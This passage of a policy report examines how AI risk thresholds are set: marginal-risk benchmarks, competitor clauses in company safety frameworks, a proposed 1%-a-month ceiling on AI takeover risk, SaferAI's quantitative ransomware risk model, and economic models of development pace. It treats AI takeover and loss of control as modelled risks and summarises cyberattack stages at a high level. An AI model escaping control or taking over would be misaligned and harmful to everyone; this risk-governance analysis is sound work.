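| EU code, acceptance | Capability tiers chosen by the company, plus a margin | Capability-based | Nothing |
| EU code, lighter checks | Material increases in risk | Comparative | An earlier reference model |
| EU code, security | Theft by specified attackers | Worst case | Downloadable models, for the exemption |
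| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Disclosure of the company's own thresholds | Capability-based | Public sources other than AI, in SB 53 |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Increases in users' ability to cause catastrophe | Capability-based, then comparative | Models of 2023, in one case |
| Anthropic, for itself | Risks that benefits do not justify | Expected loss | Competitors, in some cases |
| OpenAI | Release without safeguards at set levels | Capability-based | A competitor with weaker safeguards |
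| Google DeepMind | Release without safeguards at set levels | Capability-based | Public models, for security |

### Marginal risk is regret with a chosen benchmark

Marginal risk is the harm expected with a model minus the harm expected under some benchmark:

Σₛ p(s) · [H(release, s) − H(benchmark, s)].

Marginal risk is like expected regret, except that it counts only harm and its benchmark need not be the best available action. Capping marginal risk at c is the same as capping total expected harm at c plus the benchmark's expected harm, so a riskier benchmark allows more total expected harm.

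Williams and colleagues explain that companies favor this measure because people can often tell whether one tool is more dangerous than another without knowing exactly how dangerous either is. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

The benchmark can matter more than the model. Suppose criminals always use the most dangerous tool they can get, and with a new model they would cause 33 units of harm a year. The table gives the harm they would cause with only the tools in each benchmark.

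| Benchmark | Expected harm | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 | 23 |
| AI models of 2023 | 12 | 21 |
| A competitor's model with good safeguards | 18 | 15 |
| The riskiest model available today | 30 | 3 |

Under a cap of 5, the new model passes only when compared with the riskiest model available, while a cap of 20 also lets it pass against the careful competitor. A company that can choose which competitor its model is compared with has an obvious reason to choose a reckless one.

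In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish pre-AI baselines, which leave out existing AI models, from post-AI baselines, which include them. A pre-AI baseline shows how much danger people face because of AI, while a post-AI baseline shows how much a particular release would add, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. In the example, withholding the model prevents 3 units of harm rather than 23, because criminals would still have the riskiest existing model.

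But a post-AI figure does not account for how others react to a release. If the release leads competitors to rush out their own models or weaken their safeguards, the resulting harm is part of the release's marginal risk, and leaving it out understates that risk.

### How small increases add up

A post-AI benchmark moves with every release. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to be at most 20% riskier than the riskiest one available, and developers use the whole allowance. If the risk starts at 1, five releases raise it to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 and 2.49, all within the rule. Three companies that each release two models a year would reach 2.49 in ten months. After ten releases, the risk would be about six times its starting level.

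The same drift can occur under a rule that allows no increase in risk. If tests cannot detect a difference smaller than 20%, a model that is 19% riskier than its predecessor appears equally safe, and then becomes the benchmark for the next one. Drug regulators face this problem when they compare each new treatment with the last.

A fixed benchmark stops the drift. If the regulator keeps comparing new models with the original risk of 1, the second release fails because its risk of 1.44 is above the limit of 1.2. But a developer may then fail because of danger it cannot prevent. In the table above, a cap of 15 measured against the tools of 2023 would block the new model even though criminals could already do almost as much harm without it. Whether that is unfair depends on whether someone is also dealing with the model that already lets criminals do that harm.

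### When a competitor is the benchmark

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has such a model, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

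Google DeepMind says in its September 2025 framework that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It may lower its recommended security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

To rely on such a clause, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues consider each of these very difficult to establish. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. A company also sees only some of a competitor's safeguards, and if it wants to save money, it may be too ready to believe that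 they are weak.

Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues argue that the last condition is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can be more dangerous together. Accidents increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds to them even if the first is worse. For loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1% risk have a combined risk of 1.99%.

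Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies have models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is necessary for it, so both could stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts hold every owner liable.

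These clauses also differ from comparative rules in other industries. European railway law requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe, but the clauses set no such requirement for a competitor's AI model. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They expect competitor clauses to erode standards either suddenly, when one company drops its safeguards and others follow, or gradually, through many small increases in risk that each look harmless.

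OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits sudden erosion of safeguards, because a company that keeps the promise cannot end up less protective than the worst company. It does less to limit gradual erosion, because safeguards slightly better than the worst company's will protect against less and less of the danger as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

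Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for everyone.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

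In the release example, the argument has two parts. The first is that harm from other companies' models occurs whatever Anthropic does, so it should not count against Anthropic's own release. This is the standard argument for using regret rather than a worst-case rule, and it is sound within limits. The second is that withholding a model also causes harm, through lost influence and research. This is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how competitors would have behaved if Anthropic had fallen behind.

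Every leading developer can also make the same argument. If three companies each reason that the other two will continue, all three continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone stop. Anthropic accepts this diagnosis and therefore calls for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety arguments. Until such bodies exist, its policy leaves the collective problem unsolved.

Anthropic attaches several conditions to marginal-risk reasoning:

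- It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.
- If it relies partly on marginal risk when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.
- If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

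The first condition matters most for the ratchet, because people can see that the total is rising only if someone reports it. However, it requires disclosure but sets no level at which Anthropic must stop.

Anthropic's policy includes two promises to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers the case that worries critics most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

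Some critics dispute that Anthropic merely responds to other companies. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly admits this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company can do most to improve others' practices when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field.

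The policy leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious than it has promised. That month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the policy did not require the pause, outsiders cannot count on Anthropic to make a similar decision again.

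### A ceiling of 1% a month

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed something close to a true expected-harm target. The US government would give several independent assessors the same access as employees at each leading company. The assessors would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

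The group derives the figure from a forecast of the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. For the sake of example, it assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. It thinks that regulation could cut the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk r, then

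1 − (1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.40,

which gives r ≈ 0.94%, or roughly 1%. At full speed, the same calculation gives about 2.5%.

The total risk depends on the number of companies and the length of the dangerous period, which a monthly ceiling doesn't control. With a fourth company, a ceiling of 1% would allow a total risk of about 52% instead of 42%. Slowing down makes the dangerous period longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up. If slowing down extended the period to 30 months, three companies at the ceiling would create a total risk of about 60%. To hold the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the ceiling to about 0.57% a month, or set a limit for the whole period and divide it up, as aviation regulators did with their limit on accidents.

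The proposal's ceiling also depends on a comparison, although it looks absolute. The 40% behind it is what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. The group would tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and could relax it if China sped up. A company that stays under the ceiling is therefore about as safe as the group thinks American policy can make it, which is not safe by any ordinary standard.

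The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome could include human extinction. Yet the group thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to meet while AI is changing so fast. Companies might need detailed plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

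The group also worries that the plan works only if the assessors are competent and their numbers are accurate, and that companies will press them to find little risk. Because the estimates are matters of judgement, a government could also use them to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years to produce results. The group still considers a well-run version the best of its options, because it would reward companies for reducing risk and not just for slowing down. The group suggests starting with simpler limits that auditors can check more easily, such as rules on how companies use their computing power.

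### Proposals for federal law

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

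Two months later, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would improve the evidence about risk and let outsiders check it. The speed limits would restrict something easier to observe than harm, much as capability thresholds do. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development neither feasible nor desirable, and writes that good choices can make the risks very small but never zero.

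The law would have to settle how small the risk must be, or leave that to the companies, as California and the EU have done. Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sees a better chance for them once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though any bill Democrats pass may face resistance from the White House.

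## How well can the expected harm of a frontier model be estimated?

A law that caps the risk from AI models can work only if someone can estimate that risk. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published a detailed attempt in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

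### From test scores to dollars

The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possible scenarios, then worked with four security experts to narrow them to nine. They favoured attacks that have been common and that AI seemed likely to make easier. The nine range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs.

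The second step breaks each scenario into factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success breaks down further into a probability for each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities are multiplied.

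The third step is to set a baseline that assumes attackers get no real help from AI. The table gives the baseline for gangs that attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The low and high figures are 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
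| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Reaching other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The best estimates multiply to a 6.4% probability of success. Murray and colleagues assume ten gangs that each attack 200 companies a year and cause about $0.8 million in damage per success, so expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year. The probability of success would be 0.1% if every step had its low value and 43% if every step had its high value. Those extremes are unlikely, but small errors in the same direction also multiply. If each of the nine estimates were 10% too high, the product would be 2.4 times the true value.

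In the fourth step, the researchers chose two sets of hacking tests as evidence of what an AI model can do. Cybench consists of competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Neither fits every factor. For ransom negotiations, they settled on Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption.

The fifth step links test results to the factors by asking experts questions such as how likely a gang would be to get into a company's network if its AI could solve one particular test and every easier one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that relying on judgement is justified because many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that American nuclear regulators use expert estimates too.

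SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware scenario required 50 such judgements from each expert. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project, SaferAI puts this process at $10,000 and eight weeks per scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

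The last step is a simulation that picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of expected harm instead of a single figure.

### How much the estimates vary

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had none. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce harm. The explanation from the simulated experts was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

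The simulated experts also made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, so they can be compared with the human panel. The table gives the figures for yearly harm.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tests used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

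Better AI nearly doubles the most likely figure, but the high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The uncertainty at a given level of AI is therefore much larger than the difference between the two levels.

The human experts expected AI to increase harm by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The harm estimates for the eight scenarios that no human panel assessed may therefore be too low.

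The human experts disagreed mainly about quantities, and more so for harder tests. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. To check whether experts did this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of that expert's estimates from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a figure three times lower than it. Another gave the same estimate however hard the test was.

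The researchers also had to convert the AI's test results roughly, because the experts had imagined an AI that solves every task up to some level of difficulty, while real models solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones. On BountyBench, the best model the researchers knew of had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 of 47 tasks ranked from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113 and treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks add up to 105. This rule is easy to apply, but there is no evidence that a model able to solve those five tasks would help a criminal as much as one able to solve the 14 easiest.

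### Checks against reality

SaferAI tested parts of the process. In one trial, the researchers falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. They also used their baseline to calculate the total ransoms collected by ransomware gangs of every kind, and got about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

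These checks support the baseline but not the estimates of what AI adds, which SaferAI has yet to compare with real incidents. SaferAI has made at least one testable prediction, which is that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per gang that both steal and lock data should rise by enough for security firms to notice. If it does rise, the cause would still be hard to identify, because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

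Some of the method's simplifications raise its estimates. It assumes that attackers can get past all of a model's safeguards and that companies do not improve their defences. The BIS, a Basel-based organisation of central banks, considers it an open question whether the newest models will strengthen or weaken cyber resilience overall.

Other simplifications lower estimates of expected harm. If nobody has yet tried some kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives a forecast of zero. The method also treats most factors as independent, although more criminals will attack if attacks succeed more often. Suppose 1,000 attacks with a 2% success rate and 9,000 attacks with an 18% success rate are equally likely. The expected number of successful attacks is 820, but multiplying the average number of attacks, 5,000, by the average success rate,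 10%, gives only 500.

Uncertainty on this scale is normal for cyber risk, with or without AI. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on assumptions about disruption and recovery. The news report *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds* describes research on financial firms in which different statistical techniques, applied to historical loss data, gave very different results.

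### Biological attacks and broader methods

Cybercrime is common enough to supply a baseline, but biological attacks are so rare that most of the factors have to come from judgement. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who estimates how hypothetical test results would change the risk. For example, Righetti supposes a test shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, then estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become.

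An experiment could measure the 10%, but not the other factors. Suppose a million people have the relevant education and one in a million would attempt an attack in a given year. The AI then adds 0.1 capable attackers a year. If 5% of capable attackers would start an epidemic, the yearly probability rises by 0.5 percentage points. If only one in ten million would attempt an attack, the increase is 0.05 points.

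Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use, to AI in general. They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Assessors choose broad bands instead of exact probabilities. This better reflects how little they know, but multiplying the bands widens the range. If the top of each band is ten times the bottom, three bands together give a thousandfold range.

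### A few rare disasters can outweigh everything else

Suppose that each year a model creates a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million. The accident contributes 1 expected death a year and the disaster contributes 100. The table shows what happens if the estimate for the disaster is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths from the disaster | Total with the accident |
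|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

The same error in the accident's probability would move the total only from 101 to about 100 or 110, so an assessor could study common accidents for years and barely improve the estimate.

Experience helps little in estimating the probability of a rare disaster. The chance of a century without one is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and about 99% if it is 1 in 10,000, so such a century would hardly favour one figure over the other. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster, and even that assumes the risk stays the same while AI changes.

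SaferAI's method is weak at accounting for rare, extreme losses. Its experts give a range for the average damage per attack, but few people can judge how much a very rare outcome adds to an average. Murray and colleagues concede that this probably understates the total when extreme losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. Even so, the human experts' distribution for AI-assisted ransomware was so skewed that its mean exceeded three quarters of the simulated results.

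### Why estimate at all?

SaferAI's main precedent is the 1975 reactor safety study, which also faced heavy criticism. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that the main source of risk was seemingly minor faults rather than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults. The study's ranking of dangers proved useful even though experts disputed its probabilities.

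Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether a model is safe can compare their figures for each factor, and may find that they differ only on how many ransomware gangs would use it. Errors are also easier to notice when a forecast is numerical. If a ransomware forecast predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, the forecasting method needs to be revised. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any outcome.

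A release decision implies some estimate of expected harm, even if the developer refuses to make one. In the earlier release example, a developer who releases fully to minimise expected loss is acting as if the severe state had a probability below about 4.5%. A developer who justifies a release by saying its benefits exceed its risks is also making a claim about expected loss, and others can reasonably ask for the figures.

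### False precision

The $102 million baseline depends on many choices, including the assumed cost of recovering from an attack. Murray and colleagues use $650,000, based on a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos. The previous year's survey gave $1.5 million for companies of similar size, which would raise expected harm to $213 million. SaferAI explains its choice and includes the higher figure in its range. But a company that wanted a low estimate, or a campaign group that wanted a high one, could make a dozen such choices in the same direction and cite a respectable source for each.

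The structure of the risk model gives its author even more influence. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter argued that experts who agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total harm must disagree about how the narrow answers combine. Asking them only the narrow questions would hide that disagreement in "an organizer-chosen model". The commenter would instead give experts full information about an AI model and ask them directly how much damage to expect, so that they could account for better defences, government intervention and new kinds of attack.

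SaferAI replied that experts who answer a broad question often have different scenarios in mind, and cited older research in which narrow questions led to better estimates. It also wants to know which factors cause the harm, which a single total can't show. Both arguments are reasonable, and SaferAI hopes to ask both broad and narrow questions once it has the resources. If the experts' direct estimate were ten times the model's result, the gap would suggest that the model omits something they consider important.

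A government could make the estimate harder to steer by choosing the experts itself, fixing the scenarios before it sees any results, and publishing every assumption. It does not yet have an agreed method to adopt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, because the technology is changing so quickly. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions and considers them better suited to comparing risks and setting priorities.

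Comparisons are more reliable because some errors cancel. If SaferAI has counted twice as many gangs as exist, the baseline and the estimate with AI are both double what they should be, but the ratio between them is still right. These errors do not cancel when a cap is set on added harm, because the added harm depends on the size of the baseline. If AI doubles the harm from ransomware, it adds $102 million to a baseline of $102 million, but only about $10 million if the true baseline is a tenth of that.

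### What should a target do with a range?

An assessor who reports a range still has to say how it compares with the cap. The middle estimate in the disaster table is 101 expected deaths a year, but if the three probabilities are equally credible, the average of the three estimates is 371. Under a cap of 200, the model passes on the middle estimate and fails on the average. The average is the correct figure for a target on expected harm, because expected harm averages over uncertainty about the probability as well as over outcomes.

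However, the average is very sensitive to the most pessimistic expert. If eight experts put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 100,000 and a ninth puts it at 1 in 100, the average implies about 1,120 expected deaths, compared with 10 from the eight experts' estimate. The ninth expert may be the only one who has understood the danger, or may be wrong. Because the choice of panel can decide the result, a target that uses an average also needs rules for selecting experts and for testing their judgement on questions with known answers.

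A stricter target would require the high end of the range to stay under the cap. With a cap of $500 million a year, the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI would fail because its 95th percentile is $1.7 billion, even though its most likely figure is $103 million. Like the test for new drugs, this target gives the developer a reason to pay for better evidence. But it also rewards overconfidence, because a model is easier to approve when the panel gives narrow ranges. SaferAI's simulated experts were cheaper and less uncertain than the human ones, so a developer would have two reasons to prefer them.

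Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may want the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than its average. A regulator could limit the chance of more than 1,000 deaths to 1 in 100,000 a year. Common accidents and catastrophes would then have separate limits, and evidence about accidents could not offset ignorance about catastrophes. But a single limit would not distinguish a disaster that kills 2,000 people from one that kills a billion, so the regulator would need several, with lower permitted probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators already have for system failures.

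If the whole estimated range is on one side of the cap, more precision would not change the decision. If the cap falls inside the range, a regulator can allow a limited release that the developer can reverse, while the developer gathers evidence. This works for ransomware, where new data arrive every month, but not for a disaster that has never happened, because waiting produces almost no evidence about its probability.

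In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that for the worst outcomes, all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements that apply however unlikely a failure seems. They want the same for AI, but note that such requirements are hard to verify in a system whose developers cannot fully explain how it works.

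## What do the rules recommend for the pace of AI development?

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to develop AI in general, as well as whether to release individual models. Economists have mostly approached this question by maximising expected welfare, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss. A study from November 2026 uses minimax regret instead.

### Growth against extinction

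Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = 10% ÷ δ.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth. The right side is 10 if δ is 1%, so AI is worth using for a while, but it is 5 if δ is 2%, so society should stop at once. The recommendation changes at a δ of about 1.7%. Jones describes the 1% and 2% values as "completely made up".

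How long to continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would be worth only 7 on a scale where death is 0 and life today is 6.

| γ | Years of use if δ is 1% | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of use if δ is 2% | Largest one-time risk worth taking | Same, if AI also halves mortality |
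|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 0 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last two columns come from a second model, in which society faces the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI. Longer lives make a large risk acceptable even when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. So two people who agree on the danger can still disagree about whether to stop if only one of them expects AI to cure diseases.

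Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and calculates the best level of spending on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk over ten years is 1% and spending could eliminate half of it, the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and the same formula gives zero below about 0.24%. The best level of spending changes more gradually with risk than the decision to stop or continue does, but a developer would still have to know whether the risk was nearer 0.2% or 1%.

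### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) leaves out curvature because its planner values every unit of output equally. It recommends caution because some uses of AI may be impossible to reverse. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to do more damage than it is worth, half the sectors using it cannot switch back. The planner grows more confident that no disaster will happen the longer none does. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck.

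If the initial probability of disaster is 20%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula gives about 14 years at 2%, 32 at 10% and 57 at 40%. This time changes less abruptly than in Jones's first model because waiting provides information, and every 14 years without a disaster halve the odds that one is coming.

Faster progress in the new technology lengthens the wait for adoption to almost 60 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that damage grows with capability. When they hold damage constant in the *Online Appendix*, adoption is much quicker, and faster progress speeds it up further.

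They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) considers regulators who learn about harms from real use, and finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Staged release also relies on learning from use. The best pace therefore depends on how people learn as well as on the probability they start with.

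### Dividing a company's computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to the narrower question of how a leading AI company's computing power should be divided among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and services for customers. A regulator has to fix the split before anyone knows how well safety research works.

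The scenario is the one behind the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an AI takeover. Gan adds the assumption that, at full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

The risk in any month is

(risk at the current capability + risk per step forward × speed) × e^(−S),

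where S is the safety knowledge gained so far. If the monthly risks add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down gives knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with its square root. Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only about 37%.

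The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. The value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to i costs them

1 − √(i / 45%).

The main budget is 11.5% of the services customers would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If research keeps its 50% share, the customers' share can fall to about 35%, which leaves nearly 15% for safety. If safety research then works as in Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

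If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the best split would be the same and the risk would end at about 16%. The initial risk doesn't affect the split because the regulator has already decided how much service to sacrifice, which is the trade-off that Jones's models try to calculate. The split does depend on how sharply the returns to computing power diminish. If the value of services rises with the fourth root of computing power instead of the square root, the best constant split cuts capability research to about 38%.

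### Thirteen possible safety technologies

Gan's list of states contains 13 versions of how safety research might work. The menu contains 11,804 constant splits, in steps of half a percentage point. The chosen split must meet both limits in all 13 states. Among the splits that do, Gan picks the one that minimises

max over states θ of [P_θ(split) − P_θ(best split for θ)],

where P_θ is the probability of catastrophe in state θ. The best split for θ is the one that a regulator who knew the state would choose from the same menu, within the same limits. The unit of regret is thus a percentage point of catastrophe probability.

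The result is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. This assumes that customers can use all the computing power freed from capability research at the end of the period.

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed (%) | Catastrophe with the chosen split (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00 | 58.05 | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92 | 96.75 | 0.00 |
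| Half as productive | 93.54 | 88.38 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11 | 30.71 | 0.00 |
| Grows more productive as models improve | 77.93 | 62.49 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge partly fails to carry over to stronger models | 87.37 | 77.08 | 0.00 |
| Learning grows with the company's total computing power | 59.22 | 35.23 | 0.00 |
| Some danger continues after the period | 95.60 | 84.68 | 0.00 |
| More danger continues after the period | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0.00 |
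| Half as productive at first, improves, partly fails to carry over | 96.71 | 94.46 | 0.00 |
| Also advances capability | 75.00 | 58.68 | 5.44 |
| Also advances capability, weak, partly fails to carry over | 98.64 | 98.06 | 0.24 |
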